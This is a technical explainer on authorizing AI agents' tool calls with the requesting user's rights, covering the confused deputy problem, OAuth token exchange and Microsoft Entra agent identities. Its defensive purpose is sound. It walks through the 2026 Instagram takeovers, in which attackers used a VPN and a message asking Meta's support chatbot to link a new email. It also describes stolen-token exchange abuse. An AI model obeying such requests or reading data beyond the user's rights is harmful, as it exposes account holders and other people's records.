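# Checking an AI agent's tool calls against the permissions of the user who asked

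## Whose permissions are checked when an agent calls a tool?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which tools to call to carry out a request. A tool is ordinary software with a name and inputs, such as a function that fetches a document, a search over customer records, or a payment service. The model only writes a tool call, a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments (the values to run it with). The program around the model passes that call to the service that does the work.

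Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside systems. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) divides an MCP system into a host, the application a person types into; a client, the part of the host that sends the calls; and a server, which offers the tools and connects to the data behind them. In the paper's example, a person asks a booking assistant for a flight from London to New York next week, and the model uses tools to search, choose a seat, reserve and pay. The person never typed a flight number, so the model has to supply one when it makes the reservation.

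In most earlier software a programmer settled in advance where each value would come from: a field on a form, say, or the row a user clicked. An agent has no such fixed wiring. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one step of an agent as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, including the tool and its arguments; $f$ is the language model; $p$ is the user's prompt; $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the list of earlier actions and their results; and $M_t$ is what the agent has stored from past sessions. The sign $\sim$ means that the action is sampled from the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. So a record number in a tool call depends on everything in the model's context, including text that neither the user nor the developer wrote, and the same request can yield a different number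 each time.

Suppose a company's staff use an assistant of this kind, and the company's document store holds 10,000 documents. The assistant's own account, a service identity, can read all of them. Ana, who works in purchasing, can read 120. She asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's contract. The model searches, looks over the results and writes a call to the `read_document` tool with the argument 7412.

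Document 7412 may be one of Ana's 120, or it may be one of the other 9,880. It could be a contract with a similar title from another department, a number the model carried over wrongly from earlier in the conversation, or the very contract Ana had in mind, which she has no right to see. The store receives the same number in every case, and the number doesn't show who may read the document. The store, or a program in front of it, has to look up whether Ana may read 7412, and it can do that only if the request is identified as Ana's.

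### What an access token establishes

Programs usually pass that knowledge to each other using OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. Before OAuth, a person who wanted one service to use their data at another had to hand over their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains that this gave the outside application far more access than it needed, and that the person could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all of them. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a separate credential that grants limited permission. In Hardt's example, a woman lets a printing service fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site without telling it her password.

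Four parties take part. The resource owner can grant access to a resource, and Hardt calls a resource owner who is a person an end-user. The client is the application that wants access, here the printing service. The authorization server checks who the user is, obtains her approval and issues the token. The resource server holds the photos and decides whether to honour the token. The client first asks for permission. Once the user approves, the client trades proof of the approval for a token at the authorization server, then presents the token to the resource server with each request.

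In the company, Ana is the user, the assistant is the client, the company's login system is the authorization server and the document store is the resource server. Ana does not own the supplier's contract in any legal sense, but the role only requires that she be able to grant access to it. (An OAuth client and an MCP client are different notions that share a word. The first is a party asking for permission, the second a component that sends messages.)

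OAuth does not specify the token's format. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Bertocci) standardises a common one, a signed set of named fields that the resource server can read and verify on its own. The relevant fields are filled in below for two tokens the assistant might hold.

| Field | Meaning | Token for Ana's request | Token for the assistant's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
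| `sub` (subject) | whom the token represents | Ana | the assistant |
| `aud` (audience) | the service that should accept it | the document store | the document store |
| `scope` | the kinds of operation it permits | read documents | read documents |
| `exp` (expiry) | when it stops working | in ten minutes | in ten minutes |
| `client_id` | the application that requested it | the assistant | the assistant |

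The two tokens differ only in the subject field. Bertocci says the subject should be the user if a user took part in granting the token, and otherwise an identifier for the client application. He also warns that if applications may choose their own identifiers, one could register under the identifier of a powerful user. A store that checks only the subject would then treat the application as that user.

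On receiving a token the store runs a fixed series of tests. It checks that the token is of the right type and comes from the expected authorization server, that the audience field contains the store's own identifier, that the signature is genuine and that the expiry time has not passed. One failure and it must reject the token. (The specimen token in the standard lasts 245 days, which suits a printed example better than it would suit an agent.)

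Both tokens in the table pass all these tests, which establish who is calling and that the credential is good. Security engineers call this authentication. Authorization is the separate question of whether this caller may read this document, and Bertocci leaves the details of how a resource server decides it outside the standard. The scope does not help much, because "read documents" permits a kind of operation and does not specify document 7412. A store that validates tokens perfectly and then returns whichever document number the model wrote has not checked whether the caller may read that document.

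### Service identity and delegated rights

With the second token, the assistant acts under its service identity. It can get this token through OAuth's client credentials procedure, in which the application authenticates as itself and no user takes part. Hardt intends the procedure for an application acting on its own behalf, or on terms arranged beforehand with the authorization server. It is convenient because a developer sets up one account once, no employee has to approve access, and the assistant can work when nobody is logged in. It may be the right choice for a nightly job that rebuilds a search index.

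The first token gives the assistant delegated rights, the part of Ana's permissions that it may use on her behalf. These rights can never extend beyond her 120 documents, and the token's scope can limit them further, for example by letting the assistant read documents but not delete them. Such a token takes more work to obtain, particularly when the assistant must trade one token for another to reach the next service, which is called token exchange.

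Problems start when a developer chooses the service identity and then lets many people give it instructions. Errico and colleagues observe that MCP tools often hold "ambient authority" beyond what they need. A program has ambient authority when it only has to name an object and an operation, and the system grants the request based on the program's own identity, without checking whom it is acting for. The assistant's account at the document store has this kind of authority over 10,000 documents. When Ana makes a request, the model supplies the document number, and the account's permissions authorize the call.

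### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, gave this arrangement its name in computer security. It tells what Hardy called a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write any file in that directory, which also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one day a user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the compiler to open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

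Hardy traced the accident to the compiler's having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own privilege, with no way to indicate which it was using for which file. He also observed that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the privilege. The same can happen to an agent. If an assistant's account can read only the canteen menu and the holiday calendar, nobody can use it to reach restricted documents. Once an administrator extends that account to contracts, users can get around the store's access control through the assistant, even though its prompt and model haven't changed.

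After the accident, Tymshare added a way for the compiler to "switch hats" and request a file on the user's authority. This would have prevented the accident, but some applications soon needed more than two hats. Checking file names against a list of sensitive ones was also inadequate, because a user might have a legitimate reason to write to some file in that directory, and the list would need a new entry for each new file. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability instead of a file name. A document number only identifies a record, so stores that use such numbers have to look up the right to access it separately.

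Siu and colleagues give the problem a formal condition for agents. Let $R$ be the set of permissions, written as pairs, so that $(x, y) \in R$ means that $x$ may access $y$. A user who has logged in starts a task, and the agent takes an action that accesses some target. The agent is a confused deputy when

$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R$$

The user has no right to the target, but the agent does, and the access goes through. In their example, an employee who cannot open the personnel database asks an agent to show everybody's salary. The agent can open the database, and it runs the query.

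The first half of the condition is false for Ana's own 120 documents, so the assistant may fetch any of them. Both halves are true for the other 9,880, so a successful call on any of those makes the assistant a confused deputy. The condition does not depend on motive. It applies whether Ana is a thief or typed a vague question, and whether the model was tricked or picked the wrong row of a search result.

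The condition also explains why the store cannot solve the problem with the service token alone. The store receives a request from the assistant for document 7412. It can test the second half of the condition, whether the assistant may read 7412, but the answer is always yes. To test the first half, whether Ana may read it, the store needs Ana's name, which the service token does not contain.

Siu and colleagues class the confused deputy as a failure of what they call source authorization, which requires that the agent's instructions come from someone authenticated. This is odd, because the salary-seeking employee has logged in and so meets that requirement. Their data isolation rule comes closer. It requires that whoever supplied an argument have permission to send it to the tool call's destination, and the employee has no such permission for the personnel database. But that rule would miss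 a case like Ana's if the number 7412 came from a search tool that itself has access to the store. The two-part condition catches both cases because it depends on who asked, regardless of where the number came from, so it is the better guide for someone building a store.

### The Instagram takeovers of 2026

In March 2026 Meta announced that its AI support assistant would serve all Facebook and Instagram accounts and would be able to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. By the end of May, videos on Telegram showed how to use the assistant to steal an account. As Krebs on Security (2026) described the method, the attacker first used a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the target's home town. The attacker then requested a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant and asked it to attach a new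 email address to the account. One message that 404 Media reproduced begins "Just link my new email address" and gives the victim's username and the attacker's address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which allowed the attacker to set a new password. Accounts taken over around that time included those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the senior enlisted member of the US Space Force.

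Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, gives the company's explanation. Users who had lost access could ask the support tool to email them a password reset link. The system was supposed to verify that the address they gave matched the one on file for the account. Because of "a bug in a separate code path", it did not, and it sent the link to whatever address the requester had supplied. Meta maintained that the AI tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended". That is a fair description of a confused deputy, although it also suited a company that was selling AI support. The assistant passed on a well-formed request, and the step that should have checked it against the account's records failed to do so.

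Meta discovered the problem on 31 May and disabled the tool the same day, but it is less clear when the problem began. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that a second filing, in Maine, put the start at around 17 April, about 44 days earlier. MacRumors (2026), however, relayed a 404 Media report that hackers had known of the exploit since March. Both could be right, since a trick may circulate among a few people for weeks before anyone uses it widely.

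The Maine filing gave the number of people affected as 20,225. That figure is better read as a maximum, although Whittaker reported it as "at least 20,225". According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted accounts without two-factor authentication whose password someone had reset through the tool and which an intruder had probably entered. The rightful owners may have made some of those resets.

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof besides the password at login, such as a code sent to a phone. Press reports disagree on whether it protected anyone. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that the attackers bypassed it entirely, and MacRumors that they appeared to have done so in some cases. Meta wrote that an intruder could log in only where the owner had not enabled it. Meta's figure of 20,225 accounts cannot settle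 the question, because it excludes accounts with two-factor authentication. The attackers' own statements are better evidence. According to Krebs on Security, the people who released the Telegram video said that the exploit failed on accounts with a second factor, though they had every reason to boast of the opposite. The confusion probably arose because attackers could request a reset even for a protected account, as Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* noted, and an observer could easily have reported such a request as a successful login. On balance, the exposed accounts were those without a second factor, though IBTimes UK's *'The Chatbot Asked No Questions'* noted that some researchers maintained otherwise.

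The case fits the formal condition with one adjustment, because Siu and colleagues assume a logged-in user, and people use account recovery because they cannot log in. The recovery system could start a reset on any account, the stranger in the chat had no right to any account but their own, and the reset went through. The system had no reliable way to connect the stranger with an account. It relied on signals such as location, which, as MacRumors pointed out, a VPN easily defeats. Before relaunching the tool, Meta promised to check the email address against the account's existing details before any reset. This check stands in for a login, because only a person who controls the mailbox on file can then receive the reset link.

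### Why a better model does not supply the missing check

Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* argues that neither a more capable model nor a stricter instruction would have stopped the Instagram chatbot from handing over the accounts. The attacker controls the conversation, so the decision has to be made somewhere the conversation cannot affect. The essay shows the change in a few lines of code. The faulty function takes an account and a new address and links them. The corrected one also takes the identity of the person asking and refuses unless that person owns the account. That identity comes from the login session, so no wording in the chat can alter it.

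The sketch doesn't quite work as a repair for Instagram, because a locked-out user has no login session to take an identity from. It does work for Ana, who logged in to the assistant this morning, so the assistant can pass her identity to the store with each call. The check is only reliable if that identity comes from her login session. If a developer wrote the tool so that the model filled in the user's name as an argument, the store would be checking a value the model had generated, and a persuasive message could change it from Ana to the head of legal.

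The company could still rely on the prompt and instruct the model never to open a document that the user may not read. The model would then need to know which documents those are. The store holds the list of Ana's 120 documents, which changes whenever someone joins or leaves a project. A copy in the prompt would be out of date within days, and the model might still misread it. The instruction also wouldn't guarantee that the model complies. If a very good model picked a forbidden document once in 10,000 calls, and the staff made 200,000 calls a month, twenty documents a month would reach the wrong reader. An attacker could also keep trying until the model made such a mistake, or plant instructions in a document that the model reads, a technique known as prompt injection.

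There is a less obvious difficulty, and I think it is the decisive one.

A less obvious but decisive problem is that the confused deputy becomes more effective as the model gets better at working out what people want and getting it. Suppose Ana asks for a contract by its exact title, and the contract lies outside her 120. A weak model may fail to find it, but a strong one will find it, read it and summarise it faithfully, as she asked.

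Stack Overflow also claims that much of the protection in such systems historically came from people, such as a support worker who noticed that a stranger was rerouting a celebrity's recovery email and refused. This may overstate how reliable support workers are. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that attackers also talk human support staff into granting access, and that chatbots are open to the same persuasion. A model that pauses over a suspicious request is useful, as an alert support worker is, but neither can tell a true story from a convincing false one. Comparing the requested address with the one on file does not depend on the story.

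### What a shared account does to the log

The choice of identity also determines what a company can find out afterwards. Suppose a confidential contract leaks and investigators open the document store's log. If the assistant uses its service identity, the log lists the assistant as the reader of document 7412 at 10:04 and of every other document anyone has requested through it, so Ana's reads look the same as the legal director's. The investigators can try to match the times against the assistant's own record of conversations, if it kept one, but then they are relying on the program whose conduct is in question.

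Misuse also becomes harder to spot as it happens. If Ana's own account suddenly opened 400 documents outside purchasing, that would stand out. But the assistant's account opens documents from every department all day, so almost nothing it does looks unusual. A Stack Overflow essay on the Instagram abuse, which ran for about six weeks, argues that what mattered was whether anyone could see one privileged action being repeated for unrelated accounts. The essay recommends recording the person, session and prompt behind each action, and Errico and colleagues likewise propose authenticating each user separately and tracing actions from end to end.

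A shared service account also prevents the company from cutting off one person at the store without cutting off everyone. OAuth set out to fix a similar problem with password sharing, where a user could not cut off one application without cutting off all of them. If the company suspects that Ana's login is compromised, it can bar her from the assistant, but the store has no permission of hers to withdraw, because her requests arrive under the shared account.

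A token with Ana as its subject fixes most of this, provided the store logs `client_id` as well as `sub`. The entry for 10:04 then shows both Ana and the assistant that was acting for her. If the store logs only `sub`, the assistant's reads look the same as those Ana made in her browser, and the assistant's mistakes are recorded as hers.

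## How does a service obtain a token that represents the user?

Ana logs in to a chat page in her browser, not to the document store, and the company's login system gives the page a token to send with her messages. The token's audience is the assistant, so the document store must reject it, and MCP forbids servers to pass such tokens along in any case. The assistant needs a second token that still has Ana as its subject but has the document store as its audience, and it has to get this token without asking her to log in again.

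The assistant can exchange the token it received for one that suits the next service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), usually called RFC 8693, standardised the messages for this exchange. In OAuth terms, the assistant is a resource server to the chat page and a client to the login system.

### The exchange, message by message

Decoded, Ana's login token might look like this:

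```json
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "assistant",
  "client_id": "chat-page",
  "scope": "assistant.chat",
  "exp": 1796382000,
  "may_act": { "sub": "assistant" }
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the issuer, the company's login system. The expiry time is given in seconds since the start of 1970 and here means 11:00 a.m. The `may_act` field marks the assistant as a party that may act for Ana.

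The assistant also holds a token for itself, with `assistant` as the subject, which it got through the client credentials procedure. At 10:04 it sends both tokens to the login system. (The line breaks are for reading. A real request would also encode the punctuation and declare its content type.)

```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example
Authorization: Basic <the assistant's identifier and secret>

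grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=<Ana's login token>
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=<the assistant's own token>
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&audience=document-store
&scope=documents.read
```

The grant type identifies the OAuth procedure the client is requesting. The subject token represents the person the assistant is making the request for, and the actor token represents the party that will use the resulting token. The client can identify the target service by logical name in `audience` or by network address in `resource`. Only the grant type, the subject token and its type are required. A client that sends an actor token must also state that token's type.

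The login system authenticates the assistant from the `Authorization` line, then validates each token. For signed tokens like these, it checks the signature, the issuer and the expiry time. It also has to decide whether the assistant may act for Ana, and can use the `may_act` field to do so. Finally, it decides whether to issue a token for this service with this scope. If either token is invalid or unacceptable, Jones and colleagues require the error `invalid_request`. A server that will not issue a token for the requested service should return `invalid_target`.

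If everything is in order, the reply is an ordinary OAuth response with one extra field for the type of token:

```
{
  "access_token": "<the new token>",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 600,
  "issued_token_type": "urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token"
}
```

The new token decodes to:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "document-store",
  "client_id": "assistant",
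  "scope": "documents.read",
  "exp": 1796379240,
  "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
}
```

It expires at 10:14, and the new token in the standard's example lasts one minute. The assistant sends the store a request for document 7412 with this token in the `Authorization` header. The token has the right audience, a genuine signature, and Ana as its subject.

The model has no part in this. Ordinary program code around it sends the exchange request. The model chose the document number, 7412, but that number first appears in the request to the store. The login system never receives it, so a successful exchange doesn't mean that Ana may read that document.

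### Impersonation and delegation

The assistant could have left out the actor token. The login system might then have issued this:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "document-store",
  "scope": "documents.read",
  "exp": 1796379240
}
```

Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. The store cannot distinguish the assistant from Ana within the rights the token covers. The earlier token, with its `act` field, is an example of delegation, in which the assistant keeps its own identity and the store can see that it is acting for Ana.

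With either token, a store that looks up the subject's permissions finds the same 120 documents that Ana can open. The difference matters when the store writes its log, and when the company wants stricter rules for agents than for people. With the delegation token, the store could let Ana delete a contract herself but refuse the same deletion when the assistant requests it. The store couldn't apply that rule with the impersonation token, which doesn't show that the request came from the assistant.

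An appendix to the standard gives a full set of messages for impersonation and delegation, and its impersonation example includes a note that delegation is impossible with only a subject token. The authorization server has already authenticated the assistant, but this only identifies the party requesting the token, which need not be the party that will act. In the appendix's delegation example, the actor is an administrator acting for a user, and the server could not have identified the administrator from the client's credentials. Sending an actor token doesn't guarantee delegation either, because the server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties.

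Two open-source authorization servers follow the remark. According to authentik's *Token exchange*, the server issues a token with an `act` field if the request includes an actor token, and a token that records no acting party if it doesn't. Support for the `act` field arrived in version 2026.8. Keycloak's *Configuring and using token exchange* describes the same choice between the two modes, based on whether the request includes an actor token. Keycloak also rejects a request without an actor token if the user's token contains `may_act`, so the assistant could not use Ana's login token to get a token without its own name by leaving out the actor token.

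In practice, an impersonation token may still identify the application, either in `client_id` or, as in Keycloak's examples, in `azp` (authorized party). The `act` field adds an explicit statement that one party is acting for another. Every user token has a requesting application, including the token Ana's browser gets when she opens the store herself, so a store that relies on `client_id` needs its own list of which applications are agents.

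### The actor claim

The value of `act` is a small set of fields that identify the actor. Usually `sub` is enough, but `iss` can be added if two issuers might use the same name for different actors. Fields such as expiry time or audience have no meaning inside `act` because they apply to the whole token.

Actors can also nest. Suppose the document store keeps older contracts in a separate archive and has to fetch one for Ana. It exchanges the token it received from the assistant for a token that the archive will accept:

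```json
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "contract-archive",
  "scope": "archive.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "document-store",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, here the document store, and the actors nested inside it are earlier ones. An investigator reading the archive's log can follow the request back through the store and the assistant to Ana.

However, the archive may not use that history to decide on access, because Jones and colleagues require the recipient to consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. If the archive's owner barred AI agents from sealed contracts and the assistant called the archive directly, the archive would find `assistant` as the current actor and refuse. When the request comes through the document store, the current actor is the document store, and the standard forbids the archive to refuse because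 of the assistant. The ban then works only if the document store also enforces it or the login system declines the exchange. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, surveyed standards for agents and judged that OAuth handles one hop of delegation well but not chains of hops.

Before the exchange, the user's token can include an optional `may_act` field, which identifies a party authorized to act for her, while the `act` field in the new token identifies the party that is doing so. In the example, `may_act` in Ana's login token lets the login system approve the assistant's request without consulting a separate list. A server can also decide from its own policy. For instance, authentik can tie an actor to a parent user and then rejects any exchange in which the subject is someone else, so a personal agent that belongs to Ana could not act for the legal director.

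Keycloak adds `may_act` to a user's token only after both an administrator and the user have approved the delegation. When Ana logs in, the chat page requests a special scope that identifies the assistant as her delegate. Keycloak checks that an administrator has permitted the assistant to act for her, then shows her a consent screen, which she must approve at every login. At the exchange, Keycloak checks that the party in `may_act` matches the owner of the actor token, that the requesting client was entitled to hold both tokens, and that the subject and the actor differ.

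If the administrator's permission is missing, Keycloak silently drops the special scope. Ana's login succeeds, and the problem appears only when the exchange fails. More seriously, an administrator can configure Keycloak to write a fixed `may_act` value into tokens without the permission check or the consent screen. The exchange accepts that value unless the company turns on an additional policy that repeats the checks. Keycloak still labels the delegation feature a preview and leaves it off by default.

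### What the standard leaves to each deployment

The standard defines a request and a response but leaves the trust arrangements and the security properties of the tokens out of scope, so two servers that comply with it can give Ana's assistant quite different rights. Adoption has also been slow. Keycloak (2025) announced official support in version 26.2, in May 2025, more than five years after the standard was published.

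Whether the new token must be narrower than the old one is an open question. Otsuka and colleagues regard it as the defining constraint of delegation that each hop must narrow the permitted actions. The standard has no such rule, and by default Keycloak lets a client request scopes and audiences that the user's token lacked. Ana's login token had the scope `assistant.chat` and her new token has `documents.read`, so a strict test for narrowing would have refused the exchange.

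The test is hard to apply because each service defines its own scopes, and those of two services are rarely comparable. Keycloak has an optional policy that allows only scopes already in the user's token. With that policy on, Ana's login token would need `documents.read` and every other scope the assistant might need later in the day. The token in her browser would then be the broadest one in use, which defeats part of the purpose.

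With a wider scope, the assistant still can't exceed Ana's own rights, provided the store checks them, but it has more of those rights than she agreed to when she opened the chat page. Keycloak can be stricter here too. If an administrator has marked the requesting client as needing consent, the exchange succeeds only when the user has already consented to every scope in the request.

If the assistant's developer forgets to include `scope`, authentik issues a token with no scopes, and the first call to the store fails. Keycloak issues a token with the client's default scopes, whatever an administrator has set them to. authentik's behavior is safer for an agent because the developer finds out about the mistake at once.

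Token exchange also leaves revocation unresolved. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the two tokens. Suppose the company learns at 10:05 that somebody else is using Ana's session, and revokes her login token. The store token still works until 10:14, because the store checks its signature and expiry without consulting the login system. Keycloak works this way by design, on the grounds that tracking chains of access tokens would add too much overhead, and advises administrators to keep the tokens short-lived. If the store looks up Ana's permissions at every call, the company can cut off access immediately by removing them there.

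The answer changes if the assistant also holds a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a client can use to get new access tokens when the user is away. Jones and colleagues expect that an exchange typically won't produce one, but they allow it when a client must keep working after the original credential expires. Keycloak doesn't issue refresh tokens in an exchange unless an administrator enables them, and it ties them to the user's existing session. It does track these refresh tokens, so revoking Ana's login token would also revoke a refresh token that the assistant got from it, along with tokens from later exchanges in the chain.

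### Several scopes at several services

A client may list more than one target service and more than one scope in a single request. The two lists do not pair up. If $S$ is the set of scopes and $T$ the set of services, the client is asking for every combination:

$$S \times T = \{(s, t) : s \in S,\ t \in T\}$$

Suppose Ana asks the assistant to summarise the supplier's contract and cancel Thursday's meeting with the supplier. The assistant needs to read at the document store and delete at the calendar. If it requests one token with the scopes `read` and `delete` and both services as audiences, it is requesting four rights, including the right to delete documents. If the model then mistakenly calls the document store to delete a contract that Ana may delete, the token permits it. Separate tokens, one for reading at the document store and one for deleting at the calendar, give the assistant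 only the two rights it needs. A single token with five scopes and six services as audiences would carry 30 rights, though some would have no effect because not every service defines every scope.

An authorization server can reject such a request with `invalid_target`, and Jones and colleagues advise clients to limit what they request, particularly the number of services. Keycloak accepts several audiences but recommends using only one. authentik accepts only one, so the problem can't occur there.

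### Microsoft Entra's on-behalf-of flow

Many companies use Microsoft Entra ID as their login system, and it has its own version of this procedure, the on-behalf-of flow. Microsoft describes it with two services: the client calls API A with a token whose audience is API A, and API A trades that token for one that API B will accept. In Ana's case the assistant is API A and the document store is API B. The body of the assistant's request would read:

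```
grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:jwt-bearer
&client_id=<the assistant>
&client_secret=<the assistant's secret>
&assertion=<Ana's login token>
&scope=api://document-store/documents.read
&requested_token_use=on_behalf_of
```

The grant type is an older one, in which a client presents a signed token as its authorization, and the last parameter tells Entra to treat the request as an on-behalf-of exchange. A service can prove its identity with a certificate instead of a secret. Most parts of the request have a counterpart in the standard:

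| Purpose | Token exchange standard | Entra's on-behalf-of flow |
|---|---|---|
| User's token | `subject_token` | `assertion` |
| Acting service | client credentials, and `actor_token` for delegation | client credentials only |
| Target service | `audience` or `resource` | the first part of `scope` |
| User in the new token | `sub` | `oid` and `sub` |
| Acting service in the new token | `act`, if the server issues it | `appid` or `azp` |

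Entra takes the target service from the scope. According to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026), a set of engineering notes, Entra silently ignores a separate `resource` parameter. authentik doesn't support that parameter either, but it rejects requests that include it, so that the client can't wrongly assume the token is restricted to the service it named.

Entra is stricter than the standard in requiring that the audience of the token in `assertion` be the application making the request. If the chat page sent the assistant a token meant for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's own services, the assistant could not redeem it and should reject it.

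The flow is also limited to delegated permissions, which in Entra are the permissions an application uses for a signed-in user. It leaves out application roles, which an application holds for itself. If an administrator has given the assistant an application role that lets it read all 10,000 documents, a token from this flow won't include that role. Microsoft says this is to stop users from gaining access to resources they shouldn't have, which protects against the confused deputy problem. The flow works only for users, so it also doesn't accept an application's own token as the starting point.

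Consent has to be given before the exchange, because the assistant's back-end service has no screen on which to ask for it. Ana can approve the chat page and the assistant together when she first logs in, or an administrator can approve them for the whole company, in which case she is not asked. The exchange can fail halfway through a task. If the document store requires a second factor and Ana logged in with only a password, Entra returns the error `interaction_required`. The assistant then has to pass this requirement back to the chat page, which asks Ana for the second factor and gets a new token.

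Microsoft's sample token for the flow identifies the user in `oid` and `sub` and the calling application in `appid`. It lists the permission `User.Read` in `scp` and has no `act` field. Tokens in Entra's newer format use `azp` instead of `appid`, and Microsoft says a service may use either field in authorization decisions. Entra's tokens therefore don't fit neatly into the standard's two categories, because they have no formal actor, but a store that reads `azp` can identify both Ana and the assistant.

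The token lacks only the history of earlier callers. If the document store used the same flow to call the archive, the archive's token would name Ana and the document store but not the assistant. Under the current-actor rule, the archive could not have used the assistant's name in its decision anyway, but the company could not trace the request back from a single log entry.

A developer who matches Ana's records across services should use the `oid` field in Microsoft's tokens, which stays the same across applications within the company. The `sub` field differs for each application, so the assistant and the document store receive different values for Ana. The store should also check whether `scp` is present, because that field appears only in tokens that represent a user. The `roles` field can hold either the user's roles or an application's own, so a store that looked only at `roles` could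 mistake the assistant's own permissions for Ana's.

### What Entra's agent identities change

In the ordinary flow, an agent is registered like any other application. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, generally available since 1 May 2026, instead provides identities designed for AI agents. A company first creates a blueprint, a template that holds credentials such as a certificate, and then creates one or more agent identities from it. An agent identity has permissions and appears in logs, but it has no credentials of its own.

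Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* shows the additional step that this requires. The chat page sends Ana's token, whose audience is now the blueprint. The blueprint proves who it is and asks for an intermediate token for one of its agents:

```
grant_type=client_credentials
&client_id=<the blueprint>
&client_assertion=<the blueprint's credential>
&scope=api://AzureADTokenExchange/.default
&fmi_path=<the agent identity>
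```

The agent identity then makes the on-behalf-of request, using the intermediate token where an ordinary application would use its secret:

```
grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:jwt-bearer
&client_id=<the agent identity>
&client_assertion_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:client-assertion-type:jwt-bearer
&client_assertion=<the intermediate token>
&assertion=<Ana's token>
&scope=api://document-store/documents.read
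&requested_token_use=on_behalf_of
```

The usual audience rule would fail here because the client is the agent identity and Ana's token is for the blueprint. Entra instead checks that the audience of Ana's token is the blueprint, and that the intermediate token comes from that same blueprint and has this agent identity as its subject.

The resulting token still has Ana in `oid`, and `azp` contains the agent identity. Microsoft adds a field called `xms_act_fct`, a list of numbers that describe the acting party, in which 11 means an agent identity. The document store can therefore apply a rule such as "agents may read but not delete" to every agent in the company, including future ones, without keeping a list of their identifiers. Another field, `xms_par_app_azp`, identifies the blueprint. Microsoft recommends logging it but advises against using it for access decisions, because a rule that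 admitted one blueprint would admit every agent created from it.

In this arrangement, users such as Ana cannot consent to an agent identity interactively, and trying to do so returns an error. Instead, an administrator consents to permissions on the blueprint, and its agents inherit them. This is probably the only workable method for a company with hundreds of agents, but it means that an agent may use Ana's rights even though she never approved that agent.

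It also concentrates risk. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) notes that a compromise of the blueprint's credentials may affect every agent identity under it. To make calls on behalf of a user, an attacker would still need that user's token, with the blueprint as its audience. If an agent also holds permissions of its own, the attacker could use those without a user's token.

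### A stolen token at a server that does not authenticate clients

Suppose the chat page writes Ana's login token to a debugging log, and someone copies it at 10:05. It is a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it. Its audience is the assistant, so on its own it lets the thief talk to the assistant as Ana until 11:00, but the document store, the calendar and the payroll system would all reject it.

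Now suppose that the login system accepts exchange requests from unidentified clients. The standard leaves this choice to the server's operator. The thief sends:

```
grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=<Ana's login token>
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&audience=document-store
&scope=documents.read documents.delete
```

The login system finds a genuine signature, the right issuer and an expiry time that has not passed, so it issues a token with Ana as its subject and the document store as its audience. The thief repeats the request with `payroll` and then with `calendar`. Jones and colleagues warn that without client authentication, anyone with a compromised token can exchange it for others. The standard doesn't require the new token to expire when the old one does, so an exchange at 10:59 could also produce a token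 that outlasts the stolen one. If the login system accepts exchanged tokens as subject tokens, the thief could keep exchanging them for new ones.

Client authentication stops a thief who has Ana's token from exchanging it, because the thief doesn't have the assistant's secret. According to authentik's documentation, the subject token does not replace the client's credentials. Keycloak refuses exchanges from public clients, which are applications that cannot keep a secret, such as code running in a browser.

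A secret alone is not quite enough. If the thief had also broken into the company's canteen-menu application, which is a registered client with a valid secret, they could use it to exchange Ana's token unless the login system checked more than the secret. The audience rule in Entra and Keycloak prevents this, because Ana's token is for the assistant and the canteen application may not redeem it. The standard does not require this check, so a company that uses another server should find out whether that server performs it.

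Another way to protect a token from theft is to bind it to a key that the rightful client holds. Keycloak accepts a bound token for exchange only from the client to which it issued that token, and only if the client proves it has the key. This stops a thief from exchanging the token, but it also stops the assistant, because Keycloak issued Ana's login token to the chat page. A company that wants both protections would have to let the assistant, rather than the page, obtain the login token.

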